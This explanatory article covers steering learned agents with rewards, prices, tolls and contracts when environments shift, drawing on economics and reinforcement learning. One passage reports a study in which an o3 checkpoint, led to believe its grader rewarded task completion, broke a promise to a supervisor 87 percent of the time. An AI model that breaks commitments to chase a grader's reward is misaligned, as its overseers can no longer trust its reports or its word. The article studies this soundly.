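# Steering learned agents with rewards, prices and penalties when the environment changes

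## Paying an agent instead of instructing it

Incentive design means steering an agent by changing the rewards, prices or penalties attached to its actions, while leaving the choice of action to the agent. Road tolls, sales commissions and pollution taxes are incentives, and so are the numerical rewards that engineers use to train a robot. Whoever sets an incentive to achieve some aim is called the principal. Economists developed the theory for people and firms, but much of the newer work concerns learned agents, which are systems whose behaviour comes from training on experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

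An incentive affects an agent's behaviour only through what the agent has learned or can work out. A payment that produced the right behaviour last year can therefore produce the wrong behaviour this year, even if nobody has changed the payment. The environment may respond differently, the agent may have stopped learning, or the instrument that determines the payment may have become faulty.

### A robot and two aisles

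For example, a warehouse robot might carry goods from a shelf to a packing table by either a slow aisle or a fast one. The fast aisle saves 3 minutes per trip, and each minute is worth 1 to the warehouse. But it runs between stacked pots, and on one trip in ten the robot breaks a pot worth 20. Breakage costs 2 per trip on average, so the fast aisle is worth 1 more per trip than the slow one.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, models such a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the robot can be in (position, load, battery), the actions it can take in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything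 from the past that still matters. The reward function is the rule that assigns the rewards, and the policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state.

A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. As Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, only the next reward counts at γ = 0, and the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps counts for about 35 percent as much.

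### Reward as payoff and reward as training signal

In economics, a reward is a payoff that an agent weighs when it chooses what to do. Ma, Han and colleagues, in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, model the situation as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader cannot act in the environment. It can only add a non-negative side payment to the reward the follower already gets for taking a given action in a given state. The follower then adopts the policy that is best for itself under the combined reward, with some randomness, and the leader looks for the payment that maximises its own return minus the cost of paying. The scheme requires a follower that takes the new payment into account.

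In machine learning, a reward can instead change the agent itself. One of the simplest learning rules keeps a preference score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. After each trip, it compares the reward with the average so far and adjusts the scores. Suppose the robot picks either aisle with probability one half, its average reward so far is 0.5, and the rule's step size is 0.1. It takes the fast aisle and breaks a pot, for a reward of 3 − 20 = −17. The rule lowers the fast aisle's score by 0.1 × 17.5 × 0.5 = 0.875 and raises the slow aisle's score by the same amount. This one accident cuts the probability of going fast from 50 percent to about 15, even though the fast aisle is better on average. The robot doesn't need to represent pots, prices or rewards for the rule to work.

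Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, based an argument on this second use. Suppose a person presses a button to deliver reward whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, which probably concern trash. If the robot later comes to understand the button, it has no evident reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any button-seeking. Turner concluded that reward will generally not be the main thing a trained agent values, though he expected generally intelligent agents to care about it secondarily. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without building a model of the environment. Turner also said when he wrote the essay that he had not analysed systems that start out as pretrained language models.

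That exception has turned out to matter, since language models are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) drive its behavior. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87 percent of the time under the first belief and 9 percent under the second. The figures for an earlier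 checkpoint were 40 and 24 percent.

So at least some trained models do weigh what they believe a grader will reward, and in this run the tendency grew with training. The result does not settle the dispute with Turner, though. His "reward optimizer" would rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without the reward, but in the promise experiment finishing the task earned the reward. Højmark and colleagues' measure also does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

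In a standard Markov decision process, reward is both the signal that trains the agent and the goal it pursues. According to slides by de Font Reaulx, it "teaches and is the target". The difference between these two uses matters to a principal as soon as a payment changes. An agent that weighs payoffs can respond to an announced price before ever paying it. An agent that is only updated by reward has to experience the new price first, so if training has ended, the change has no effect on its behavior.

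### Why not simply give orders

One reason to pay an agent instead of instructing it is that the agent often knows things the principal does not. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a traffic authority cannot know where each driver is going or which route the driver prefers. In the warehouse, the robot may know that the fast aisle would save only 1 minute on a particular trip. It should then take the slow aisle, since 1 is less than the expected breakage of 2. A standing order to go fast gets this trip wrong, but a robot that faces a penalty of 2 for going fast gets it right without the principal having to learn about the trip.

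Nobody can write a full list of orders for an agent. Economists call an agreement a complete contingent contract if it fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such a contract to a reward function that is correct everywhere, and borrows the economists' reasons why real contracts fall short. Some states can't be observed, others can be observed but not verified by a court or other enforcer, and the parties may be unable to predict, or even imagine, every state that could occur. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the point to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every pair of input and output, and there are too many possible outputs to list.

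This argument applies to incentives as well as orders. A reward function is also a contract with gaps, so a principal who pays an agent instead of instructing it still faces unforeseen cases. But paying for results needs fewer clauses when results are easier to measure than the right actions are to list. For example, the warehouse operator can count broken pots without specifying how the robot should take each corner.

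### Where a shift can enter

An environment shift is a change in how the environment responds, which situations arise, or what the principal measures, after the incentive is set or the agent is trained. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for testing reinforcement learning under disturbances, classifies shifts by where they enter the exchange between agent and environment: dynamics, observation, action, reward or cost, latency, and semantics. The table below uses these six categories and adds two rows, one for the actions available and one for the agent's learning.

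| Where the shift enters | What changes | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The response to the same action in the same state | Staff stack the pots closer to the aisle |
| Observations | The information that reaches the policy | Dust on the camera hides the pots |
| Executed actions | The command that reaches the motors | A worn brake weakens every "slow down" |
| Available actions | The menu of choices | Building work closes the slow aisle |
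| Reward measurement | The feedback for the same events | The breakage sensor misses some falls |
| Delay | The timing of sensing and acting | Steering commands arrive half a second late |
| Meaning of the goal | The scene or the task itself | The packing table moves to another bay |
| The agent's learning | Whether and how experience alters the policy | The operator switches training off |

In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, an action shift distorts the command on its way to the machine without changing the available choices, so the two kinds of change have separate rows. Their scheme leaves out learning because their tests freeze every policy before the disturbance arrives, but a scheme for incentives has to include it. A frozen agent no longer learns, so neither a new payment nor a new environment alters its policy. A relearning agent keeps updating its policy after the shift, or plans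 with an updated model of its surroundings. A frozen agent can still respond to changes in its inputs. For example, a robot whose policy takes a posted breakage rate as an input could change aisles without further training, but only if its training taught it to use that input.

In robot tests by Chen and colleagues, where a disturbance entered the system mattered more than how large it appeared. They tested a policy that turns camera images and language instructions into movements under eight kinds of disturbance. It kept 95 percent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but a third under the heaviest image blur. The blur altered only 13 percent of the image, while changes in brightness altered the same frames seven times as much and barely reduced performance. Training methods designed for robustness did better than standard ones at every level of disturbance, but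 their lead on a normalised score shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. These figures come from simulators and measure how well an agent performs its task, not how it responds to a payment.

### The aisle, worked through

The warehouse owner wants the robot to take pots into account, and considers charging it either a toll of 2 for each trip through the fast aisle, which equals the average cost of breakage per trip, or 20 for each pot it breaks. The robot earns 3 for the time it saves by taking the fast aisle and nothing for taking the slow one. Then staff move the pots, and the probability of a breakage on a fast trip rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A fast trip now costs the owner an average of 6 in broken pots and saves time worth 3, so the robot should take the slow aisle.

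| Incentive and agent | Robot's net gain from going fast, at 0.1 | At 0.3 | What it does after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll of 2, relearning | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Fast (wrong) |
| Charge of 20, relearning | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 6 = −3 | Slow (right) |
| Charge of 20, frozen | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 6 = −3 | Fast (wrong) |
| Charge of 20, relearning, 40% of breakages detected | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 | 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 | Fast (wrong) |

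Before the shift, the robot correctly takes the fast aisle in all four rows, so the owner could not have learned which arrangement was sound by watching it work.

The toll fails because it is charged on trips, and a trip costs 2 whatever happens to the pots. The owner set that amount using an estimate of the danger in the old layout. A shadow price, the charge per unit that keeps self-interested users of a limited resource within the limit, also depends on the conditions under which it was calculated. The charge for each breakage depends only on the value of a pot, so when pots break more often, the robot's expected bill rises even if the owner doesn't know that anything has changed.

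Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, modelled this choice for activities such as operating oil tankers and cranes. In his model the state cannot see how dangerous each operator's activity is, so it can tax only the amount of activity. The best such tax equals the average expected harm, and it makes every operator choose the same level of activity, which is too low for safe operators and too high for dangerous ones. Liability requires the state only to assess harm that has happened. It also gives operators a reason to take precautions, such as training the crew, which a tax on activity does not. In the same way, the charge, unlike the toll, would give the robot a reason to steer wide of the pots. Shavell conjectured that taxes suit air pollution, where a unit does much the same harm whatever its source and the source is hard to prove, and that liability suits most accidents.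 Danger in his model varies between operators but not over time, so the reasoning carries over to the moved pots only if the agent chooses again after the change.

The frozen robot keeps going fast, even though it is charged an average of 6 per trip, because the charge can no longer change its policy. A robot that can relearn, but needs ten trips to pick up the new breakage rate, still costs the owner 30 on average in the meantime. Once it has settled on the slow aisle, it also stops gathering evidence about the fast one, so if staff put the pots back, it may never find out.

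Even a robot that learns quickly responds to the charges it receives, which may differ from the damage it does. If each detected breakage incurs a charge of 20, the breakage probability is 0.3, and a fraction d of breakages is detected, the expected charge is 6d. The robot goes fast whenever 6d is less than 3, which happens when fewer than half of breakages are detected. The same faulty sensor did no harm before the shift, because the fast aisle was then the right choice even if every breakage was charged. Late charges can have the same effect as missed ones. If the charge arrives ten steps after the minutes saved and the robot's discount factor is 0.9, a charge of 20 counts for about 7. The expected charge is then about 2.1, which is again less than 3.

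Shavell's liability has this weakness too, because some injurers escape suit. His remedy is to keep liability at the full value of the harm and add a tax to make up the shortfall. If the operators are all alike, the tax equals the share of expected harm that lawsuits miss. A warehouse that detects 40 percent of breakages would keep the charge of 20 for each one it detects and add a toll of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, calculated for the old layout. When the breakage probability rises to 0.3, a relearning robot faces an expected charge of 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 for using the fast aisle, which saves only 3, so it goes slow even though the owner has not revised the toll. A smaller rise might not change the robot's behavior when it should, because the fast aisle stops being worthwhile at a probability of 0.15 but the robot keeps using it until 0.225 under the combined scheme.

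## Prices in place of orders

The warehouse owner could set a toll because it knew what a pot was worth and how often pots broke. Many principals instead know how much of a resource they can spare. A building has a limited supply of power, a fishery can sustain only a certain catch, and a robot's maker may accept a certain number of collisions per thousand hours. A principal can enforce such a limit by ordering each user to stay within it, or by charging the shadow price for every unit, so that users choose to stop at the limit.

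### From a limit to a price

Suppose an agent draws x units of power and gets a value of 10x − x²/2 from them. One more unit adds about 10 − x, so the agent draws 10 units when power is free. Only 6 are available. The usual way to solve such a problem, due to Lagrange, moves the limit into the objective:

L(x, λ) = 10x − x²/2 − λ(x − 6), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a charge on each unit above 6 and a refund on each unit below. For a given λ, the best x is where one more unit adds nothing, so 10 − x − λ = 0 and x = 10 − λ. The agent chooses the limit, x = 6, when λ = 4.

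The 6λ term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so an agent that isn't told the limit and maximises 10x − x²/2 − 4x makes the same choice. This is why the multiplier is the shadow price. The multiplier also measures what a looser limit would be worth. An allowance of d units yields 10d − d²/2, which grows at a rate of 10 − d, or 4 per unit at d = 6, so the principal should buy more power if it is available for less than 4 per unit. If the allowance were 12 units, the agent would still use only 10, and the right price would be zero.

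Suppose the agent's work becomes more valuable and the 10 in its objective becomes 14. At the old price of 4, it draws power until 14 − x = 4, so it uses 10 units. Holding it to 6 units would require a price of 8. A quota of 6 would have held without revision, but it would have prevented the agent from using more power when its work became more valuable.

Whether that is a fault depends on the reason for the limit. If the cable can carry only 6 units, the quota is right, and an agent facing the old price would overload the cable. But if the limit was the principal's estimate of how much to buy from a supplier who charges 4 per unit, 10 is now the right amount. The value of the agent's work minus the cost of power is 50 at 10 units and 42 at 6, so the quota loses 8 in value.

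### What the principal needs to know

The usual argument for prices concerns information. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. Statistics leave out such details, so no central authority can collect them. Hayek also held that economic problems arise only because things change, and concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions. That person still needs to know how scarce goods are elsewhere, which prices can show. If a new use for tin appears or a mine closes, the price of tin rises and people use less of it, although most never learn which happened.

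The tin example depends on a price that moves, and Hayek noted that prices do this job less well as they become more rigid. If a principal calculates a price once and then posts it, an agent can respond to changes in the value of its own work but not to changes in supply. In the power example, the agent can respond when its work becomes more valuable, but if a generator fails, the posted price stays at 4 and the agent has no reason to cut back.

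Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, doubted that prices reduce the information a principal needs, because he thought naming the right price takes exactly the same knowledge as naming the right quantity. In the power example, the principal had to know the agent's value function to arrive at the price of 4. Setting the cable's quota at 6 took less knowledge, because that number was a property of the cable. Weitzman also observed that companies hardly ever allocate resources internally by posting prices and letting divisions maximise profit. Ford and General Motors had run limited trials of this and gone back to ordinary planning.

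Measurement problems can also count against prices, because charging by the unit requires measuring every unit. Weitzman gave the example of an open-pit mine whose pollutants seep into the ground. The amount that escapes is hard to measure, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

### When a price beats a quota

If the principal knew everything, a price and a quota could produce identical results, so Weitzman looked for the difference in what the principal does not know. In his model a producer supplies a quantity q of some good at cost C(q), and this yields benefits B(q). For pollution, the good is clean air. The principal must announce either one price or one quantity before it knows the costs, and then has to live with it for a while. The producer does know the costs when it acts. The advantage of the price, meaning the expected benefit minus cost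 under the best price less the same figure under the best quota, is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the shock to marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit. C″ is how fast marginal cost rises as q grows, and is positive. B″ is how fast marginal benefit changes as q grows, and is negative when each further unit adds less benefit than the last. The formula treats both slopes as constant near the planned quantity and assumes that a shock changes marginal cost by the same amount at every q. Since σ² and C″² are positive, the price does better than the order when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit.

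If marginal cost is θ higher than expected, a producer facing a price cuts output by θ/C″, which brings its marginal cost back down to the price, while a producer under a quota cuts nothing. The best cut is θ/(C″ − B″), which lies between the two because marginal benefit rises as output falls. In the cases below, C″ = 1 and marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than expected, so σ² = 4.

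| | Flat marginal benefit, B″ = −0.5 | Steep marginal benefit, B″ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut when marginal cost is 2 higher | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Cut under the price | 2 | 2 |
| Cut under the quota | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of the price, Δ | 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 1 | 4 × (−2) / 2 = −4 |

Weitzman's example of the steep case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few planes mean disaster and extra ones are useless, so ordering the flights is better than offering a price and seeing how many airlines respond, even though orders will divide the work inefficiently. The power bought from a supplier is the extreme flat case, with B″ = 0. If the good is power left undrawn, the agent's change is a cost shock of 4 with C″ = 1, and the formula gives 4² × 1/2 = 8, which is the amount wasted under the quota.

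Shocks to the benefit that are independent of the cost shocks do not appear in the formula. The producer has no reason to react to them under either instrument. Likewise, in the warehouse, neither a toll per fast trip nor a cap on fast trips would have given the agent a reason to react when the pots were moved.

The assumed shape of the shock also matters. In *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) found that the analysis carries over easily when the size of the fish stock and the size of the catch contribute separately to cost, as with fish that swim in schools. For these fish, they concluded that taxes are likely to beat tradable quotas if marginal cost is the steeper curve and boats have no search costs. The analysis may fail for fish that boats have to search for.

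Weitzman pointed out that if the principal could revise its instrument continually and producers responded at once, these reasons for choosing between a price and a quantity would disappear. But more flexibility does not always help. In a later model, Weitzman let firms save permits or borrow from future allowances, and assumed that they know their costs two periods before the regulator does. Either a fixed price or a fixed quantity still gave higher expected welfare than this flexible scheme, and the original formula was enough to characterise the result.

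### Tolls that depend on traffic

A price can also follow a formula, so that it changes with conditions without anyone revising it. Congestion tolls are the best-studied case. Suppose 2 units of traffic split between two roads. The first takes a time equal to the traffic on it, x, and the second always takes 1, so the total travel time is x² + (2 − x). Without a toll, drivers fill the first road until it is as slow as the second, at x = 1, and the total is 2. The total is smallest at x = 1/2, where it is 1.75.

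A toll of 1/2 on the first road achieves this, since drivers stop joining it when x + 1/2 = 1. A toll equal to x also works, since x + x = 1 at the same point. Economists call the second a marginal-cost toll. It equals the traffic multiplied by the slope of the travel time, which is the delay that one more driver imposes on everyone else. The table gives the total travel time, not counting tolls, before and after two changes.

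| Situation | No toll | Fixed toll of 1/2 | Toll equal to x | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original roads | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Second road now takes 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 3 | 3 |
| First road now takes 2x | 2 | 1.875 | 1.889 | 1.875 |

When the second road slows down, 1.5 units of traffic use the first road under the fixed toll, but only 1 unit does under the toll equal to x. The correct amount is 1, and the traffic toll achieves it without any information about the second road. But if the first road narrows so that the correct marginal-cost toll is 2x, a toll booth that only counts cars still charges x. The fixed toll happens to remain correct in this case. A toll formula can adjust for changes that show up in its inputs, but a count of cars does not show the road's capacity.

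These calculations assume that every driver weighs a unit of toll like a unit of time. More generally, a driver with sensitivity s treats a toll of t as a delay of s × t. Brown and Marden studied how well tolls work when the designer knows only the lowest and highest possible sensitivities, S_L and S_U (*Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, 2017, and a companion analysis, *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*). They measured this by the price of anarchy, the ratio of total travel time in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total. Without tolls, this ratio can reach 4/3 on parallel roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic.

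The best multiple of the marginal-cost toll in this setting is 1/√(S_L·S_U). With r = S_L/S_U, Brown and Marden proved that it guarantees a price of anarchy of 4/3 × (1 − √r/(1 + √r)²). For fixed tolls, even ones designed for the particular network, they showed that the worst case is at least 4/3 × (1 − r/(1 + r)²). The two formulas give these figures:

| Highest sensitivity divided by lowest | Worst-case excess time, best fixed toll (at least) | Worst-case excess time, scaled marginal-cost toll |
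|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 12% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 22% | 9% |
| 100 | 32% | 22% |

A designer who misjudges drivers' sensitivities several-fold still gets most of the benefit from a traffic-dependent toll, but much less from a fixed one. The scaled toll always improves on having no toll if every road carried some traffic before tolls began. Without that condition, a toll could, for example, push the most sensitive drivers onto a very slow road that nobody used before.

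Fixed tolls can make congestion worse than having no tolls if the network changes. According to *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019), they can produce the best routing when the designer knows the network, the amount of traffic and drivers' sensitivities to tolls precisely, but no fixed tolls guarantee it if any of these is unknown. A case from Brown and Marden's proof for unknown networks can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose 4.5 units of traffic can take either a route of five identical segments, each taking a time equal to its traffic, or a road that always takes 1. A toll of 1 per segment and 4.5 on the other road gives the best split. Then a shortcut replaces the five segments with a single one, while the tolls stay the same. The first route now costs 1 in tolls and the other still costs 4.5, so all the traffic moves to the single segment. Total travel time is 20.25,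 compared with 4.5 if there were no tolls.

Brown and Marden also found a toll that can be set with almost no information. It equals κ times the sum of the road's travel time and its marginal-cost toll. As κ grows, the toll outweighs everything else in the driver's decision, and the routing approaches the best possible on any network and for any positive sensitivities to tolls. Even κ = 0.5 brought three quarters of 2,314 simulated routing problems within 1 percent of the optimum. But the guarantee holds only if tolls have no upper limit. Very high tolls may be politically impossible, and they may persuade some people not to travel, an effect the model leaves out.

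All of this assumes countless drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic. With a few large users, such as delivery fleets, marginal-cost tolls can make the outcome worse. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) gives an example in which they raise the cost of the worst equilibrium from 2 to 6. When costs rise linearly with traffic, the worst equilibrium under these tolls can have three times the cost of the optimum. Meir and Parkes showed in *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?* that the problem fades as the number of users grows, because every equilibrium under the tolls is then close to optimal.

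### Prices that update themselves

A principal that doesn't know the right price can also search for it. Constrained reinforcement learning does this during training. Besides the reward, the designer specifies a cost, such as collisions or energy used, and a limit d on its expected total. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual formulation, which has the same form as the power problem:

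max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between the two parts. It improves the policy at the current price, and then adjusts the price with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The price rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Weitzman's point about information matters less here, because the designer only has to measure the cost and compare it with the limit. However, the rule needs a limit. A principal that wants to maximise welfare rather than meet a limit has to learn the payments themselves. In Helou (2026), *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, the principal first estimates which payments change a learning agent's choices and then uses them.

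In the power example, suppose the value has risen to 14 while the price is still 4, and η = 0.5. The agent draws 10, which is 4 too many, so the price rises by 2 to 6. The agent then draws 8, and the price rises to 7, then 7.5, and so on towards 8. The excess draws add up to 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 units. In general, this total equals the required rise in the price divided by η. A larger step size reduces it, and η = 1 would reach the right price in a single round. With η = 2, though, the price jumps to 12, the agent draws only 2, the price drops back to 4, and the cycle repeats forever. The best step size depends on how strongly the agent reacts to the price, which can also change with the environment.

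For some limits, no single price holds an agent steadily at the limit. Suppose the warehouse owner wants the robot to use the fast aisle on no more than half of its trips, and each fast trip is worth 3 to the robot. The robot always takes the fast aisle when the toll is below 3 and never when it is above 3, so the updating rule moves the toll back and forth across 3. The robot may meet the limit on average over a month while breaking it every second day.

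To reduce these swings, *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) adds two terms to the rule, one for the accumulated excess and one for the change in the excess since the last update. The second term slows the change in price when the excess is already shrinking. Updating the price also creates a small environment shift for the agent, even if the world outside stays the same. A learning robot estimates how good each action is at the current price, so every revision of the price makes those estimates out of date, as *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) points out. Its method estimates the whole spread of possible returns instead of only the average, and it reports faster convergence than two standard Lagrangian methods.

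### Learned prices under changed conditions

It is hard to find direct evidence about what happens when training fixes a multiplier and the dynamics then change. Several recent experiments come close, but most keep adjusting the multiplier.

One approach lets the price differ between situations, as the traffic toll does. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a human operator sometimes takes over from a robot that is learning, and a constraint keeps the robot's actions close to the operator's. The constraint allows a larger difference where the operator's actions vary more. The method learns a function that assigns a separate multiplier to each state, and keeps updating it as the robot collects data.

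*BEE* (2026) describes how such a multiplier behaves when a robot trains in the real world. The multiplier stayed near zero in states where the policy already agreed with the human correction and was large where the two differed, so a single multiplier for all states would have averaged two quite different values. It also never settled, because each batch of corrections brought in states where the policy was wrong, and the multiplier rose again in those states. The rate of violations levelled off well above zero. The multiplier was responding to a change in which situations arise, and with this kind of response some violations continue for as long as new situations keep appearing.

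*Algorithm distillation*, a way of training a network on records of another agent's learning, produces an agent that can improve at a new task by using the record of recent episodes in its input, while its weights stay fixed. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines such agents with a multiplier that updates between episodes after deployment. The designers capped the multiplier at the largest tested value up to which the agent kept more than 75 percent of the return it earned at a price of zero. The cap was 1 in one simulated environment, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two. A price suited to one task could therefore be far off in another, although part of the spread may reflect different units of reward and cost. On average the multiplier peaked at 25 to 46 percent of its cap, mostly within the first three episodes, and then slowly declined.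 These results come from the training tasks, and the price could take longer to settle in an unfamiliar environment.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) tests an agent when the costs change but the dynamics stay the same. The agent stores predictions of which states it will visit separately from what those states cost, so it can work out the consequences of a new cost map without relearning how it moves. A change in the dynamics would make those predictions wrong. The share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal safely varied between cost maps, but the maps also differed in difficulty, and one left only a single safe line at the top and bottom, so the figures don't measure the effect of the change alone. In a separate comparison in a two-room world, two standard algorithms that use the multiplier rule incurred average costs too large to show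 clearly on the same scale as the new method's, so an updating price does not guarantee low costs even when the environment hasn't changed.

If the agent is frozen, the designer has to change its actions directly instead of raising the price. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* does this for robots that move from simulation to the real world. At each step, the system starts from the action the frozen policy proposes and searches for a nearby one that keeps the estimated risk of a high cost within bounds. A penalty on the distance between the two keeps the search close to actions familiar from training, where the cost estimates are more reliable. But those estimates also come from training, so if the real robot skids where the simulated one gripped, the correction may be wrong in the same places as the policy.

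## Calculating the payment that makes a chosen behaviour best

A price lets the agent decide how much of something to use. Sometimes the principal instead wants one particular behaviour, such as checking every parcel, and wants to know the least it must pay to get it. Economists treat this as designing a contract, a rule that pays the agent according to what happens. Computer scientists study a closely related problem called policy teaching. Both look for the smallest payment that makes the intended behaviour the one the agent judges best. Economists call such a payment incentive-compatible.

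### The cheapest payment for effort

Suppose a job succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 if it doesn't, and effort costs the agent 1. The contract pays b for success and nothing for failure. Effort is the better choice when

0.8b − 1 ≥ 0.4b

so a payment of 2.5 is enough, assuming the agent makes the effort when the two sides are equal. The principal then pays 2 on average, although the effort costs only 1. The agent keeps the difference because it could earn 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 without trying. If the principal could fine failures, a payment of 1.5 for success and a fine of 1 for failure would produce the same effort at an average cost of 1. Most of the work described here rules out fines, a condition that economists call limited liability.

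The agent chooses based on the probabilities it believes. Suppose that, from older experience, it believes effort succeeds 60 percent of the time, when the true rate is still 80 percent. The condition becomes 0.6b − 1 ≥ 0.4b, so the smallest payment that works is 5. At the true success rate, the principal pays 4 on average, twice as much as before.

An overly optimistic agent is cheaper to motivate. If it believes that effort succeeds 90 percent of the time, a payment of 2 is enough, at an average cost of 1.6. But at the true success rate, effort earns the agent 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, while idleness earns it 0.8, so it will stop trying once it learns that rate. The pessimistic agent would keep working if it learned the true rate, because its payment of 5 is more than enough. A contract that relies on an agent's mistake can therefore fail when the agent corrects the mistake, even if the environment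 has not changed.

### Working backwards

Most tasks take several steps, and what an agent does now depends on what it expects to earn later. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, set out the calculation for an agent that may be wrong about its environment. They use two transition models. The true one, μ_P(s′|s,a), is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and μ_A(s′|s,a) is the agent's estimate of it. The action costs the agent c(s,a), and the contract pays b(s,s′) when the state changes from s to s′. To induce action a at the last step, the principal solves this problem:

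minimise Σ μ_P(s′|s,a) b(s,s′)

subject to Σ μ_A(s′|s,a) b(s,s′) − c(s,a) ≥ Σ μ_A(s′|s,a′) b(s,s′) − c(s,a′) for every other action a′, and b(s,s′) ≥ 0

Each sum runs over the possible next states. The quantity to minimise uses the true model because that determines what the principal will pay, while the incentive-compatibility constraint uses the agent's model because that determines what the agent will do. Both are linear in the payments, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

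The principal solves the program for every action, chooses the action that leaves it best off after paying, and records the agent's expected gain V(s) in each state. It then moves back one step, replaces b(s,s′) in the constraint with b(s,s′) + V(s′), and repeats until it reaches the first step.

Suppose the job above is the second stage of a project. It goes ahead only if a first stage with the same probabilities and cost succeeds. An agent with correct beliefs expects to gain 1 from the second stage. In the first stage, effort is best when 0.8(b + 1) − 1 ≥ 0.4(b + 1), so a payment of 1.5 is enough, because the prospect of the second stage provides the rest of the incentive. If the principal later cancels the second stage but keeps paying 1.5 for the first, the agent will stop making the effort in the first stage.

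### An agent with an outdated model

Yılmaz and colleagues tested the calculation in 20 trials with randomly generated rewards and costs. Each environment had 5 states, 3 actions and 3 steps, and no single payment could exceed 2. They compared agents that knew the true transition model with agents that had a different one. When the models differed, the payments written in the contract added up to more, and the agent expected to earn more than it received. But the principal actually paid less than when both sides shared the true model, and ended up better off.

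The principal can achieve this by promising money for outcomes that the agent wrongly thinks are likely. Suppose customers send a compliment after 5 percent of jobs whatever the agent does, but the agent thinks effort raises the chance to 30 percent. If effort costs the agent 1, a payment of 4 per compliment is just enough to make it seem worthwhile, because the agent expects to gain 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2 per job with effort and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 without it. This is more than the 2.5 promised for success, but the principal pays only 0.2 per job on average, so the agent loses 0.8 per job when it makes the effort.

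To calculate this payment, the principal has to know what the agent believes. In a further set of experiments, it started with about 300 candidate models of the agent's beliefs and gave each the same probability. In every episode it drew one candidate at random according to these probabilities, offered the contract that would be best if that candidate were right, and watched what the agent did. It then used Bayes' rule to raise the probability of candidates that had predicted the agent's actions. The resulting states gave no evidence about the agent's beliefs, because the true environment produced them.

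When the list included the agent's actual model and each episode had three steps, the probabilities converged on that model within 200 episodes. With one step per episode, some probability sometimes settled on wrong candidates, because the agent rarely or never tried some actions and several candidates made the same predictions about the others. When Yılmaz and colleagues left the agent's model off the list, the estimates did not settle, though lists with more models close to the agent's led to smaller losses. Even small errors in the estimated model could cause the principal large losses.

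These tests favour the principal, which knows the true environment and the agent's costs and sees every action. The agent also never updates its model, although it would have good reason to if it kept earning less than it expected. In the compliment example, an agent that updated its model would eventually learn that effort brings no extra compliments, and it would stop trying.

### Policy teaching

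In policy teaching, a principal adds to the rewards an agent already has. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers a principal that can attach non-negative payments to states, up to a limit on their expected total. If the principal knows the agent's rewards, it can use a linear program to find the cheapest payments that make a given target policy best in every state.

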